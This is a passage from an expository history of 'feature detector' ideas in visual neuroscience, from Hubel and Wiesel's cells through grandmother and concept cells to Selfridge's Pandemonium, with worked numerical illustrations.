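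In 1965 Hubel and Wiesel added a third kind, the hypercomplex cell, which Mollon describes in two versions. The lower-order version differs from a complex cell in that its response depends on the length of the bar.

| Type of cell | What makes it fire | Test that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | A bar or edge at one angle and one position | A map made with small spots predicts the response |
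| Complex | A bar or edge at one angle, almost anywhere in the field | The map fails, and filling half the field with light does not help |
| Lower-order hypercomplex | A bar or edge at one angle that ends within certain limits | Lengthening the bar past the limit reduces the response |
| Higher-order hypercomplex | A narrow tongue at either of two angles, 90° apart | Turning the tongue by 90° leaves a strong response |

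Hubel and Wiesel knew the method was less reliable for complex cells. They had to find the best stimulus for these cells by trial and error, and they warned that this could make a cell's requirements seem more or less elaborate than they were.

### Building a complex cell in two steps

Since relay cells have round fields and cortical cells do not, the cortex itself must produce the preference for an angle. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that it does so in two steps.

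In the first, several on-centre relay cells, whose centres lie in a straight line on the retina, all excite one cortical cell. A slit of light along that line covers every centre, so all the relay cells fire and the cortical cell receives its maximum input. The outer parts of the relay cells' surrounds form the inhibitory flanks, which suitably placed off-centre relay cells could strengthen. A cortical cell that responds best to an edge needs input from on-centre relay cells on one side of a line and off-centre ones on the other.

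In the second step, several simple cells with the same preferred angle but slightly different positions excite one complex cell. An edge or slit at that angle excites at least one of the simple cells wherever it falls, so the complex cell responds.

A rough numerical version makes the logic easier to follow. Let each relay cell put out 1 when a thin bar crosses its centre and 0 otherwise. Let simple cell *k* add up a vertical row of five relay cells and fire only to the extent that the total exceeds 3, and let the complex cell add up the simple cells:

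$$s_k=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{j=1}^{5} r_{jk}-3\Big),\qquad c=\sum_k s_k$$

A vertical bar on row 2 gives *s*₂ = 5 − 3 = 2, and the other simple cells stay at 0, so *c* = 2. If the bar moves to row 4, *s*₄ becomes 2 and *c* is still 2. A horizontal bar crosses one centre in each row, which gives every simple cell a total of 1, and *c* is 0. Diffuse light does little, because it falls on the centres and the surrounds of the relay cells at once. (The numbers and the threshold are only for illustration. Hubel and Wiesel gave diagrams, not equations.)

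In the logical terms that Barlow used in 1969 to describe recognising cells, the first step is roughly an "and", since nearly all the relay cells in the row must fire. The match is only rough because real cells give graded responses, and without a sharp threshold, a simple cell will respond somewhat to half a bar. The second step is an "or", since any one of the simple cells is enough. It corresponds to the part of Barlow's formula that lets a cell respond to its pattern in several positions.

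The strongest support for the scheme was the arrangement of the cells. When the electrode picked up two or three cells at once, they always had the same preferred angle. The angle stayed the same as the electrode went straight down through the cortex, but changed every so often when it went in at a slant. Hubel and Wiesel concluded that the cortex contains columns, roughly half a millimetre wide at the surface, whose cells share an angle. The fields within a column were also scattered over about the right distance to account for the size of most complex fields. So the cells that would have to be connected under the scheme were neighbours. Hubel and Wiesel acknowledged that this support was circumstantial, that they had no direct evidence about how the cortex transforms its input, and that their diagrams "should not be interpreted literally".

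Hubel and Wiesel had attributed many cortical cells' preference for one direction of movement to flanks of unequal strength. Barlow and Levick pointed out that this could not explain direction preference in the rabbit's retina, where a cell prefers the same direction whether the moving spot is light or dark.

Hubel and Wiesel were struck that complex cells, which they placed after simple cells in the sequence, were less selective for position. A complex cell responds to what they called the "abstraction" of orientation, over a wide area. They suggested that this might help an animal recognise a shape wherever it falls on the retina. Several complex cells could excite a higher-order cell that would respond to one particular form. Others extended the sequence as far as "gnostic units" or "grandmother cells", each responding to one familiar object. Kunihiko Fukushima later built alternating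 simple-cell and complex-cell steps into an artificial network.

### Complex cells that fire too early

If complex cells get their input only from simple cells, they should respond later than simple cells, because a signal takes time to cross each junction between cells. Several groups tested this in the early 1970s by stimulating the optic pathway electrically and timing the responses in the cortex. Mollon reports that complex cells responded so quickly, and with so little variation in the delay, that an extra junction was unlikely. In 1971 Hoffmann and Stone found some complex cells that responded sooner than any simple cell in their sample. These complex cells almost certainly received signals directly from the relay nucleus.

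Some stimuli also excited complex cells but hardly affected simple ones. Movshon reported in 1974 that simple cells respond best to fairly slow movement, while complex cells often respond best to speeds that barely excite simple ones. The next year, Hammond and MacKay showed cats random flicker like that on a badly tuned television. When one area of the flicker moves against the rest, people see a contour around it, although the picture contains no line there. Most simple cells were unresponsive to these contours, but many complex cells responded vigorously. It is hard to see how a complex cell could respond this way if simple cells supplied most of its input.

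One alternative was that simple and complex cells belong to parallel pathways, with X-cells in the cat's retina feeding simple cells and Y-cells feeding complex cells. X-cells add up light linearly and have small fields, while Y-cells add it up nonlinearly, have larger fields and prefer brisk movement. But Singer and colleagues reported in 1975 that fibres of both kinds reach both types of cortical cell, although they had distinguished the fibres only by conduction speed. Hypercomplex cells also lost their place at the top of the hierarchy. Rose argued in 1974 that many cells usually classed as simple or complex also respond better to short bars than to long ones, so hypercomplex cells might just be extreme cases of either type.

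These findings rule out a strict sequence in which complex cells receive input only from simple cells, though simple cells may still contribute. Mollon noted that many complex cells also receive signals from other, still unidentified cortical cells. In 1977 he thought it might be time to "level" the hierarchy, but left open whether the hierarchy was wrong in principle or only in detail.

Later research has supported the first step more than the second. *The Role of Thalamic Population Synchrony* reports little if any dispute that direct input from the relay nucleus gives cells in the cortex's fourth layer their basic preference for an angle. In *Microcircuits in visual cortex*, a review of the evidence on wiring, Martin writes that circuits in which neighbouring cortical cells excite and inhibit one another also play an important part in determining what a cell prefers.

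The anatomy still seems to support the second step, from simple cells to complex ones. According to *A theory of the brain*, Martinez and colleagues found simple fields in the cat only in the layers that receive relay fibres, and complex fields at every depth, roughly as one would expect if simple cells come first. *Parallel processing in the brain's visual form system* also cites physiological studies that traced a hierarchical relationship between the two types. However, *Information maximization principle explains the emergence of complex cell-like neurons* describes an experiment in which Bardy and colleagues switched off feedback from higher areas to the primary visual cortex, and a substantial share of the complex cells then responded like simple ones. If a cell can change type in this way, "simple" and "complex" partly describe the state of a circuit, and a one-way hierarchy cannot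 fully explain the difference.

### The words in the two papers

Hubel and Wiesel did not call a cortical cell an edge detector in either their 1959 or their 1962 paper. In 1959 they wrote of a "boundary" between light and darkness and did not use the word "edge". In 1962 they began using "edge" as the name of a stimulus, a straight border between two areas of different brightness, alongside "slit" and "dark bar". They called the cells "units", "cells with simple fields" and "cells with complex fields". One of their tables sorts the complex fields by what activated them, with labels such as "activated by edge".

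Hubel and Wiesel use the word "detector" once in the paper, in quotation marks, when they compare the cat with the frog. They had found no "convex edge detectors" in the cat like those Lettvin's group found in the frog. But they thought the frog's fibres resembled the cat's complex cells, because the responses of both could not be predicted from tests with small spots of light. The frog seems to do in the retina what the cat does only in the cortex, and they guessed that this is because a frog needs to recognise only a few stereotyped patterns.

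Hubel and Wiesel often used "feature" in their papers to mean a characteristic of a cell or a receptive field, and in one place of a histogram, but never something in the picture. In the frog paper, by contrast, a feature was something about the light. Hubel and Wiesel's two papers also contain ideas about what the cells are for, but they kept these apart from their results and wrote that the significance for perception "can only be speculated upon".

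### From "activated by edge" to "edge detector"

The label appeared within three years of the second paper, in research on human perception. Howard and Webster (2011) explain the label's origin in *McCollough effect*. Howard, then known as Celeste McCollough, had discovered the effect herself. Psychologists who wore prism spectacles for days had noticed coloured fringes along upright borders such as window edges. The fringes gradually faded, but when the wearers took the spectacles off, fringes of the opposite colour appeared. After the 1962 paper, McCollough wondered whether "edge-detector cells" for vertical lines were adapting to the colour.

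To test this, she showed her students at Oberlin College vertical gratings in orange and horizontal gratings in blue. Afterwards the students reported bluish and yellowish tints that depended on the direction of the lines. Her 1965 article in *Science*, "Color Adaptation of Edge-Detectors in the Human Visual System", used the label in its title, though she had not recorded from any cell. Mollon sets out the general form of the reasoning, which was that if people have a certain kind of detector, looking at its stimulus for long enough should tire it and change what they see next.

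That is a reasonable argument for some mechanism sensitive to both angle and colour, but it does not show that the mechanism is Hubel and Wiesel's cells, or that it detects edges. Both eyes influenced 84 per cent of the cells in the 1962 study, whereas McCollough's effect generally does not pass from one eye to the other. The effect also does not always follow edges. An upright checkerboard has vertical and horizontal edges, but when the pattern is broken down into smooth stripes, the strongest ones run diagonally. Howard and Webster cite a 1978 experiment in which the colours followed the diagonal stripes.

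By 1977 "feature detector" was a textbook term. Mollon opens his chapter with a section of that name and describes a "very long" catalogue of feature detectors in the major senses, with Hubel and Wiesel's cells as the classical types. He defines them as neurons "apparently designed to detect" features of the environment that matter to the animal or help to identify objects. "Activated by edge" describes what an experimenter saw, but "designed to detect" also implies that signalling edges is the cell's job and that some later stage takes its firing to mean that an edge is there. Hubel and Wiesel had not tested either claim.

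"Edge detector" fits only some of the cells, even as a description of what excites them. Hubel and Wiesel assigned 116 of their simple cells to a particular arrangement of regions, and only 17 of those had the two-sided field that prefers an edge. Of the 70 complex cells, 14 preferred edges, bringing the total to 31 of 186, or one in six. Most of the rest responded best to a slit or a bar. These preferences can be distinct even though a slit has two edges. The complex cell with the 16° field responded to edges but hardly at all to slits. By the 1970s there was also a rival description, in which cells of this kind respond to stripes of a certain width. Some researchers inferred that the visual system breaks an image down into stripes rather than outlines.

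The response of a single cell is also not enough to identify an edge's angle. The vertical-edge filter gives 2 for both a diagonal edge at full contrast and a vertical edge at two-thirds of that contrast, so the number alone doesn't show which edge is there. A simple cell that sums its inputs has the same problem, and its firing also varies with the position and speed of the stimulus. After a person stares at slanted lines, a vertical line looks tilted, and one explanation of this effect avoids the problem by using many cells that respond to overlapping ranges of angles. Mollon traces the explanation to a hypothesis that the biophysicist Georg von Békésy introduced in 1929 and that Sutherland first extended to tilt in 1961. On this account, staring at the slanted lines weakens the cells that respond most to that slant, which shifts the peak of activity across the whole group. The angle the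 person sees depends on the position of that peak rather than on the response of any single cell.

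## The single-neuron doctrine and its critics, 1967 to the present

Between 1967 and 1972, two physiologists built theories of perception on single cells. They started from the steps Hubel and Wiesel had described, from spots to lines to corners, and supposed that similar steps continue until one cell, or a few, represent a whole object. Single cells are an unpromising basis for such a theory if the angle a person sees depends on a whole group of cells.

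### Konorski's gnostic units

In *Some New Ideas Concerning the Physiological Mechanisms of Perception* (1967), the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski pointed out that the cells respond to lines, edges and corners, which people and animals rarely notice. They see faces, animals and household objects, and picking out a line takes deliberate effort. In hearing, even effort often fails. People recognise a familiar voice at once but cannot resolve it into its component sounds.

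The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a perception corresponds to an assembly of interconnected cells, any one of which can activate the rest. Konorski thought Hubel and Wiesel's results allowed a different explanation. If relay cells converge on a cell for lines, and cells for lines converge on a cell for corners, further convergence could produce a cell for a face. He called such a cell a gnostic unit, from the Greek for knowledge. In his scheme, most cells at the lower levels are "transit units", which only pass patterns upwards, while gnostic units are "exit units", which connect to the other senses and to behaviour.

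In Konorski's theory, no stage after the gnostic unit receives information about the parts that went into it. He therefore concluded that someone who notices a single line must have formed a special gnostic unit for that line, and isn't using the line cells of the visual cortex. Hubel and Wiesel's cells would then provide input for seeing a face but would not produce the experience of an edge.

Konorski admitted that he had no direct evidence from recordings. His indirect evidence came largely from what he called unitary perceptions, in which someone recognises a familiar thing immediately, without examining it. We see an ambiguous picture in one of two ways, never as a blend of both. If an acquaintance shaves off a beard, we may not notice, or we may fail to recognise the person. A few lines are enough for a recognisable sketch, and chickens flee from a crude model of a bird as long as its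 neck is short and thick. All of this fits a cell with fixed requirements at the top of a pyramid, but it would also fit one of Hebb's assemblies if the assembly tends to activate as a whole or not at all.

Konorski also drew on the effects of brain damage, as the psychologist Charles Gross explains in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (2002). Monkeys with damage to the inferior temporal cortex, a region low on the side of the brain, had trouble telling objects apart by sight, and some people with damage in a similar place could no longer recognise faces. Konorski predicted that the cortex has separate "gnostic fields" for faces, places, emotional expressions and other categories. Gross finds this map remarkably close to what recordings and brain scans later showed. The match supports specialised regions, but a region could specialise in faces without containing any cell that stands for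 one particular face.

### Grandmothers and cardinals

Jerome Lettvin, of the frog experiments, introduced the term "grandmother cell" in a course at MIT, without knowing of Konorski's proposal. He told his students a story about a Russian neurosurgeon, Akakhi Akakhievitch, who finds about 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother, "whether animate or stuffed". The surgeon removes all of them from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's *Portnoy's Complaint*. Portnoy still remembers a red dress that walked around the house with slippers under it, but not who wore it. He understands what a mother is but doesn't know that he had one. Akakhievitch then moves on to grandmother cells. Gross dates the story to 1967 in one place and to about 1969 in another. The later date fits better, since Roth's novel came out in 1969.

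Gross defines a grandmother cell as a neuron that responds only to one specific, complex and meaningful stimulus. His definition allows many such cells for the same grandmother, and Konorski also expected several equivalent units for each perception. The objection that a person could forget their grandmother when a single cell dies therefore does not apply to the theory.

Older writers had already marked out the extremes. In 1890 William James imagined a "pontifical" cell to which a person's whole consciousness is attached. Charles Sherrington rejected this idea in 1940 in favour of "a million-fold democracy" of cells. Horace Barlow wanted something in between and proposed "cardinal" cells, since cardinals rank below the pope and there are more of them. He set out the theory in a 1972 article, "Single Units and Sensation: A Neuron Doctrine for Perceptual Psychology?", which opens with five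 dogmas. The Information Philosopher reprints them, and in paraphrase they are:

1. To understand what the nervous system does, study how individual cells interact, because behaviour depends on the pattern of these interactions. Larger and smaller scales are less informative.
2. The sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as it can. The brain may have a great many cells available, but only a few should fire at any moment. (Later researchers call this sparse coding.)
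3. The trigger features of sensory neurons match redundant patterns in the input, through experience as well as through development. A pattern is redundant when some parts of it predict others. If a straight edge runs through a picture, the pixels along it are predictable from one another, and one cell for the edge can replace many cells for the pixels.
4. A perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection of high-level neurons. Each of these stands for a pattern of events about as complex as what a word names.
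5. A high firing rate in such a neuron means high certainty that its trigger feature is present.

Some striking experiments supported the claim that experience shapes trigger features. Mollon describes how Blakemore and Cooper reared kittens in a tall cylinder lined with stripes of a single orientation. When they later recorded from the kittens' visual cortex, the cells' preferred angles clustered around the angle of the stripes. Hirsch and Spinelli fitted kittens with goggles that showed one eye three vertical bars and the other three horizontal bars. A few cells developed receptive fields of three parallel bars, matching what one eye had seen. Researchers disagreed more about how much is present before any experience. Hubel and Wiesel had found both simple and complex cells in kittens that had never seen anything, but Barlow and Pettigrew denied in 1971 that any cell in an inexperienced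 kitten truly prefers an angle.

Mollon treats "cardinal cell" as another name for a gnostic unit. Gross separates the two, because Barlow thought that a single cell could not represent all the aspects of what someone sees. The difference is large in terms of capacity. If a thousand cells fire one at a time, they can represent a thousand things. If they fire in threes, the number of possible combinations is

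$$\binom{1000}{3}=\frac{1000\times 999\times 998}{6}\approx 166\ \text{million}$$

Mollon used traffic to illustrate a problem with cells that fire in combination. Someone looking at a busy road can report that the Volkswagen is yellow and moving slowly, while the Citroën is silver and moving fast. People recognise a Volkswagen whatever its colour, so a cell for every combination of make, colour and speed wouldn't help. But if there are separate cells for "Volkswagen", "Citroën", "yellow" and "silver", all four fire at once, and their activity alone does not determine which colour goes with which car. Mollon considered this one of the least answered problems in the theory of perception, and Barlow's five dogmas do not solve it.

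### A hand against the light

In the early 1970s, Gross and colleagues reported a cell in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex that responded best to a cut-out silhouette of a monkey's hand. They also found cells that responded best to faces. Konorski, who had predicted cells for faces and hands, took these results as confirmation.

Mollon was more sceptical, because an experimenter "can never know that he has exhausted the set of stimuli" that would excite a cell, and some untried stimulus might work just as well or better. The silhouette of a hand with its fingers spread closely resembles a set of regular stripes, and other researchers had since found that stripes strongly excite cells in the primary visual areas. A similar problem had already appeared in research on hearing. In 1971 Funkenstein and colleagues reported cells in squirrel monkeys that responded to only one kind of call, or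 to calls that sounded very similar. Two years later, a more thorough study by Newman and Wollberg found that a given cell usually responded to more than one kind of call.

No experiment can remove this difficulty. Using computers to synthesise stimuli for a cell, as some experimenters now do, widens the search without completing it. But the objection applies more to the cell's name than to the measurement. If a cell fires at a hand but not at a disc of the same brightness, that difference is real whatever else the cell may respond to. The experimenter can then narrow the description by testing specific alternative descriptions, as Lettvin's group did when they moved the fly-sized object together with its background. For the hand cell, an obvious test would be stripes with the same spacing as the fingers.

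The evidence for cells that preferred faces was stronger, and several other laboratories replicated and extended the findings, starting about ten years later. Most of these cells were not grandmother cells, because even the most selective usually responded to a variety of other faces, though less strongly. Gross thinks that a particular face probably corresponds to a pattern of activity across a specialised group of cells. Monkeys may have many more cells for faces than for bananas because they need to tell apart faces that look very similar. Training can also make cells in this region highly selective for arbitrary objects, which Gross considers closer to what Konorski had in mind.

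### One number for two quantities

The nine-weight filter's output of 2, which could mean either a diagonal edge or a fainter vertical one, is a problem that testing more stimuli won't solve. Adding the horizontal-edge filter does solve it, here for a diagonal patch with rows (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1):

| Patch | Vertical-edge unit | Horizontal-edge unit |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal edge, full contrast | 2 | 2 |
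| Vertical edge, two-thirds contrast | 2 | 0 |

For a patch whose brightness rises steadily in one direction, the calculation is exact. Let *g* be the increase in brightness per pixel and θ the angle between that direction and the horizontal, from 0° to 90°. The vertical-edge unit then gives *V* and the horizontal-edge unit *H*:

$$V=6g\cos\theta,\qquad H=6g\sin\theta,\qquad \frac{H}{V}=\tan\theta,\qquad \sqrt{V^2+H^2}=6g$$

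The ratio of the two activations depends only on the angle, and their combined size depends only on the steepness of the change. The angle can't be determined from either unit's activation alone, although the label "vertical edge" seems to describe an angle.

Some evidence suggests that the visual system separates the two quantities in a comparable way. Mollon reports that after someone stares at a pattern of stripes, similar stripes seem to have less contrast, especially those of the same width. Stripes of that width still appear equally wide, but slightly wider ones look even wider and slightly narrower ones even narrower. We would expect this if perceived width depends on which cells are most active, and perceived contrast on how strongly they fire. Mollon cautions that such effects reveal only how the brain represents the pattern at the stage where adaptation occurs.

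Barlow's view that firing rate signals certainty offers a partial defence. A faint vertical edge is weaker evidence of a vertical edge than a strong one, so a lower rate is appropriate. The diagonal edge is harder to explain this way, because at full contrast it is very good evidence that the edge is not vertical, yet the unit still gives 2. The certainty has to come from comparing several cells, perhaps through inhibition between them. This fits Barlow's dogma that a few neurons together correspond to a perception, but not the idea that each neuron's rate can be interpreted on its own.

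### Edges or stripes

In the 1960s some vision scientists began to use gratings, which are patterns of stripes whose brightness varies as a sine wave. A grating's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles in one degree of visual angle. Adding up enough gratings with suitable frequencies, angles and strengths can reproduce any image, much as adding up pure tones can reproduce any sound. Mollon credits Campbell and Robson (1968) with suspecting that the visual system contains channels tuned to particular spatial frequencies. Physiologists then found single cells tuned this way in cats and primates.

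This led to the view that the cells others had called edge detectors were filters. A detector signals whether something is there, while a filter passes on some components of a signal more strongly than others, as the bass control on a radio does. Some researchers who believed that the visual system breaks an image into striped patterns, called gratings, also proposed that people recognise objects by the resulting Fourier spectrum, the list of gratings that make up the image.

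The nine-weight filter shows how one unit can fit both descriptions. Suppose it receives a grating of upright stripes whose brightness varies between 0 and 1 and repeats every *p* pixels. The response depends on where the stripes fall. At the best position, it is

$$a_{\max}=3\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{p}\right),\qquad p\ge 2$$

The filter's peak response to a grating is 3 when the stripes repeat every four pixels, 2.1 for every eight, and 1.1 for every sixteen. It is 0 for every two, because the filter's left and right columns then always cover pixels of equal brightness. So among edges the filter responds most strongly to a vertical one, and among gratings to one that repeats every four pixels. Both preferences follow from the same nine weights, and nothing in the unit makes either description more correct.

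Mollon's treatment suggests that the doctrine can accommodate spatial frequency, which he lists as a recent addition to the features that the visual system extracts. The visual system could use it to measure how dense a texture is, which helps to separate an object from its background and to judge distance. On that view, feature detectors still exist, but they detect a property of surfaces rather than of outlines. The equivalence between edges and gratings is also exact only for units that add up their input linearly. Many complex cells do not, so a few tests with gratings will not necessarily predict how they respond to edges, and experiments can show which description fits better.

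### What the response is for

The vision scientist David Marr argued that even a description of a cell's responses to every possible stimulus would leave out an essential part of the explanation. The epilogue to his book *Vision*, which The Information Philosopher quotes, contains an imagined conversation about a longer version of Barlow's first dogma. Barlow had written that describing a nerve cell's activity, as it influences other cells and responds to their influence, is enough for a functional understanding of the nervous system. Marr agreed that nothing else in the brain is "looking at what the cells are doing", but he objected that Barlow had left out the computational theory, which explains what a system computes and why.

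The nine-weight filter illustrates the complaint. Its weights describe it completely, but they don't explain why anyone would want to subtract the left side of a patch from the right. Part of the reason is that a surface's brightness depends on the lighting, while sudden differences in brightness often mark where one object ends and another begins. Measuring the filter wouldn't reveal this, because it is a fact about lighting and objects.

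Marr also thought the field had stalled. In a passage that Barwich (2019) quotes in *The Value of Failure in Science*, he wrote that the 1970s had produced no discoveries as dramatic as those of the 1950s and 1960s, and that nobody had recorded "new and clear high-level correlates of perception". This was a little harsh, given the face cells, but other laboratories had barely begun to confirm those.

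Barlow's dogmas about using few active neurons and about matching redundant patterns are claims about the purpose of sensory coding, as was his earlier idea of a "password". They would explain why a brain might have cells for edges. But they are too general to show what a particular cell contributes to, say, judging distance rather than recognising a face.

In 1988 Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski used an artificial network to show that a receptive field can be misleading about a unit's function. They trained the network to work out how a smooth surface curves from the shading in an image of it. When they examined the units in its middle layer as a physiologist would examine cells, they found receptive fields like those that had led researchers to call cortical cells "bar detectors" and "edge detectors", even though they had not trained the network to find bars or edges. Lehky and Sejnowski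 argued that a unit's function depends on its "projective field", the later units it acts on, as well as on its receptive field.

The filter with nine weights has the same ambiguity. It outputs 3 both for a patch that brightens gradually from left to right, with rows of (0, ½, 1), and for a sharp edge, with rows of (0, 0, 1). "Edge detector" is a reasonable name if the next layer uses this output to trace outlines, but it is wrong if the next layer uses it to estimate the slope of a surface, even though the weights are identical.

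The finding is a strong argument against the common practice of naming a cell after the stimulus that excites it. It does not contradict Barlow's first dogma, since the longer version explicitly includes a cell's influence on other cells. But physiologists could map a receptive field in an afternoon and had no comparable way to find out what a cell's output did, whereas Lehky and Sejnowski could look up every connection in their network.

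### Cells that take part in several tasks

Unlike the cells described so far, many cells in the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, have no simple preference. Rigotti and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. Single cells responded to mixtures of several aspects of the task, and these mixtures varied from cell to cell in a seemingly disordered way. Yet the researchers could still decode each aspect from the population, even after removing each cell's selectivity for it from the data.

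That sounds paradoxical, but two cells are enough to show how it can happen. In this invented example, a monkey sees picture 0 or picture 1 while doing task 0 or task 1:

| Picture | Task | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | silent | silent |
| 0 | 1 | fires | fires |
| 1 | 0 | fires | silent |
| 1 | 1 | silent | fires |

Each cell fires in half of the cases with picture 0 and half of those with picture 1. A physiologist who recorded from either cell alone and averaged over the tasks would conclude that it has nothing to do with the pictures. But the two cells together identify the picture, which is always 0 when both fire or both stay silent and always 1 when only one fires.

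Mixed responses can also make later processing easier. Suppose the monkey should press a lever if either a light or a tone comes on, but not if both do. Let *a* be 1 when the light is on and *b* be 1 when the tone is on. A later cell that weighs up *a* and *b* and fires above a threshold cannot follow this rule. If the light alone and the tone alone each push it over the threshold, both together push it over as well. With a mixed cell *m* that fires only when both are on, a simple sum is enough:

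$$a+b-2m$$

The total is 1 for either signal alone and 0 for both or neither.

Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) give a more general reason to expect such cells. Training a monkey on one demanding task engages about 40 per cent of randomly sampled prefrontal cells. If each cell could do only one job, the monkey would run out of cells after two or three tasks. They conclude that many prefrontal and parietal cells work on several tasks and behave differently in different contexts, as if they belonged to different groups. Neuroscience News' *Brain Flexibility* summarises a more recent study in which neurons of the medial prefrontal cortex combine varied sensory information with possible responses.

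A defender of the single-neuron doctrine could fairly reply that Barlow wrote about perception, that the prefrontal cortex is not a sensory area, and that the findings do not show that cells in the visual cortex work the same way. But Barlow's high-level neurons were supposed to represent the sort of thing a word names, and no word names a combination such as "picture 0 in task 1, or picture 1 in task 0", to which a mixed cell might respond. A defender could still call that combination a trigger feature, but if every pattern of responses counts as one, the claim that cells have trigger features is no longer informative.

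### Concept cells

The best evidence on the other side comes from people with severe epilepsy. Before operating on some of these patients, surgeons implant electrodes, often in the medial temporal lobe, deep in the side of the brain, to find out where the seizures start. During the hospital stay, which may last a week or two, some patients agree to look at pictures while researchers record from single cells.

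In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported a cell that fired at seven different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and at none of 80 other pictures. A cell in another patient fired at pictures of Halle Berry and also at her written name. In a later study, a cell responded to pictures of Luke Skywalker, the *Star Wars* character, and to his written and spoken name. Researchers now call these concept cells. Mollon's explanation of the hand cell is hard to apply to them, because a photograph of Halle Berry and the letters of her name have no shape in common. A cell that responds to both is presumably responding to what they refer to. If that is its feature, the feature is not a visual property of either stimulus, and a person has to learn the connection between the two.

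Even so, Mollon's point about untried stimuli applies. Suppose the 80 other pictures had been a random sample of everything the patient could recognise. If the cell responds to a fraction *q* of those things, the chance that it stays silent for all 80 is

$$(1-q)^{80}$$

This falls to 5 per cent when *q* is about 0.037. For someone who can recognise 10,000 people and things, the result is therefore compatible with a cell that responds to about 370 of them. The next day, the same cell also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. The Luke Skywalker cell also responded to Yoda.

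Researchers have also used how often they find such cells to estimate how many respond to each concept. In a typical session they record from up to a hundred neurons and show about a hundred pictures, and around 15 of the neurons respond to at least one picture. From figures like these, they estimate that at most about a million of the roughly one billion neurons in the medial temporal lobe respond to a given concept. If each concept activates one neuron in a thousand, each neuron must respond on average to about ten concepts in 10,000. This is much closer to Barlow's small selection of cardinal cells than to Sherrington's democracy, but it isn't one cell per concept. The true numbers may be lower, since the pictures usually showed familiar people and things, which tend to activate more cells.

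Concept cells also probably don't do the job that Konorski gave to gnostic units, which was to recognise things. People with damage to the medial temporal lobe can still recognise what they see, but they have great difficulty forming new lasting memories. The cell for Jennifer Aniston may therefore help a patient remember seeing her picture in hospital, rather than identify her. That might also explain why some of these cells respond to two people from the same television series, since memories often depend on such associations.

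In Lettvin's story, a surgeon performs the decisive test by removing the cells and checking whether the memory is gone. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016) reports no known case of a person losing the ability to recognise one highly familiar object and nothing else, and takes this as evidence that such cells do not exist. The argument has some force, but strokes and injuries destroy whole patches of tissue. If the cells for one grandmother are scattered among those for other people, such damage would never remove them selectively.

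Experts still disagreed about the term "grandmother cell" decades after Lettvin's lecture. In 2009 Barlow, who had rejected grandmother cells in 1972, wrote that they exist and that researchers can now record from them reliably. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers took a similar position that year. David Plaut and James McClelland opposed it, and so did Quian Quiroga, whose own recordings had done most to revive the idea. Part of the disagreement is about the definition. A cell that responds to both Luke Skywalker and Yoda is not a grandmother cell for Luke Skywalker, but it might count as one for Jedi.

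The single-cell view lasted partly because it is easy to picture. Mollon thought the gnostic unit appealed to people because it makes clear how recognition happens and what it is, and because they could easily imagine connecting such a unit to another that controls a movement. Barwich adds that the view combined three well-supported findings: neurons respond selectively, specialised cells cluster in particular regions, and signals converge from one stage to the next. Early computational models of the brain seemed abstract by comparison, while a physiologist could hope to find a grandmother cell with an electrode. Hubel doubted that such a cell existed, but in a passage Barwich quotes he conceded that "we have no good alternative to offer". By 2019 Barwich judged that neuroscientists had mostly forgotten the grandmother cell without ever disproving it.

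## Features chosen by engineers and features found by training, 1955 to 2012

Physiologists who named a cell after its stimulus had to defend the name, but for engineers building machines to read letters in the same decades, a feature was a measurement that helped the machine sort its inputs correctly. Nothing in the machine had to "detect" the feature, and it didn't have to correspond to anything a person would notice.

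Oliver Selfridge, who worked on pattern recognition at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, said in 1955 that recognising a pattern means extracting the significant features of the data from a background of irrelevant detail. Which features are significant depends on the task. Minsky put this more bluntly in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey written in 1960: "Distinctions which cannot be exploited are not worth recognizing." In *Pattern Recognition by Machine*, a magazine article from the same year, Selfridge (1960) had little doubt that computers could think, but wrote that they still could not perceive.

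### Selfridge's demons

In *Pandemonium*, the program that had influenced Lettvin's work on the frog, Selfridge (1959) proposed a machine made of many small routines, which he called demons, running at the same time in four layers. The data demons at the bottom hold the image. Each computational demon, or subdemon, calculates something from it. Each letter has one cognitive demon, which adds up evidence from the subdemons and "shrieks" more loudly the more evidence it has. A decision demon at the top picks the loudest. The textbook *Sensation & Perception, 4e* (Oxford University Press) calls the second layer "feature demons", which makes the scheme sound more like a set of feature detectors than Selfridge's own term does.

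Each cognitive demon computes a weighted sum. If subdemon *j* puts out *d*, and cognitive demon *i* gives it the weight *w*, the loudness of the shriek is

$$s_i=\sum_j w_{ij}\,d_j$$

Suppose the image is a slightly smudged H, and the machine has to choose between A and H. (The numbers are invented.)

| Subdemon measures | Output | Weight for A | Weight for H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed loop | 0.1 | 2 | −2 |
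| Crossbar | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Two uprights | 0.8 | 0 | 2 |

The demon for A totals 0.2 + 0.9 + 0 = 1.1 and the demon for H totals −0.2 + 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.3, so the machine outputs H.

The machine learns in two ways. First, it adjusts the weights by hill-climbing, which means trying small changes and keeping those that improve the score. Second, it discards subdemons of little worth and makes new ones from the survivors, either by altering a copy of one at random ("mutated fission") or by combining the outputs of two ("conjugation"). Selfridge measured a subdemon's worth roughly by the total size of its weights, ignoring their signs. Replacing subdemons is practical only because they hardly depend on one another. Selfridge argued that nearly independent modules are easier to modify than a machine in which every part interacts with every other.

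By this measure, the crossbar subdemon in the example is worth 2, the same as the one for uprights. But it adds 0.9 to both letters, so it can never affect the choice between them. A measurement can therefore have a large weight without being useful, and engineers needed better tests.

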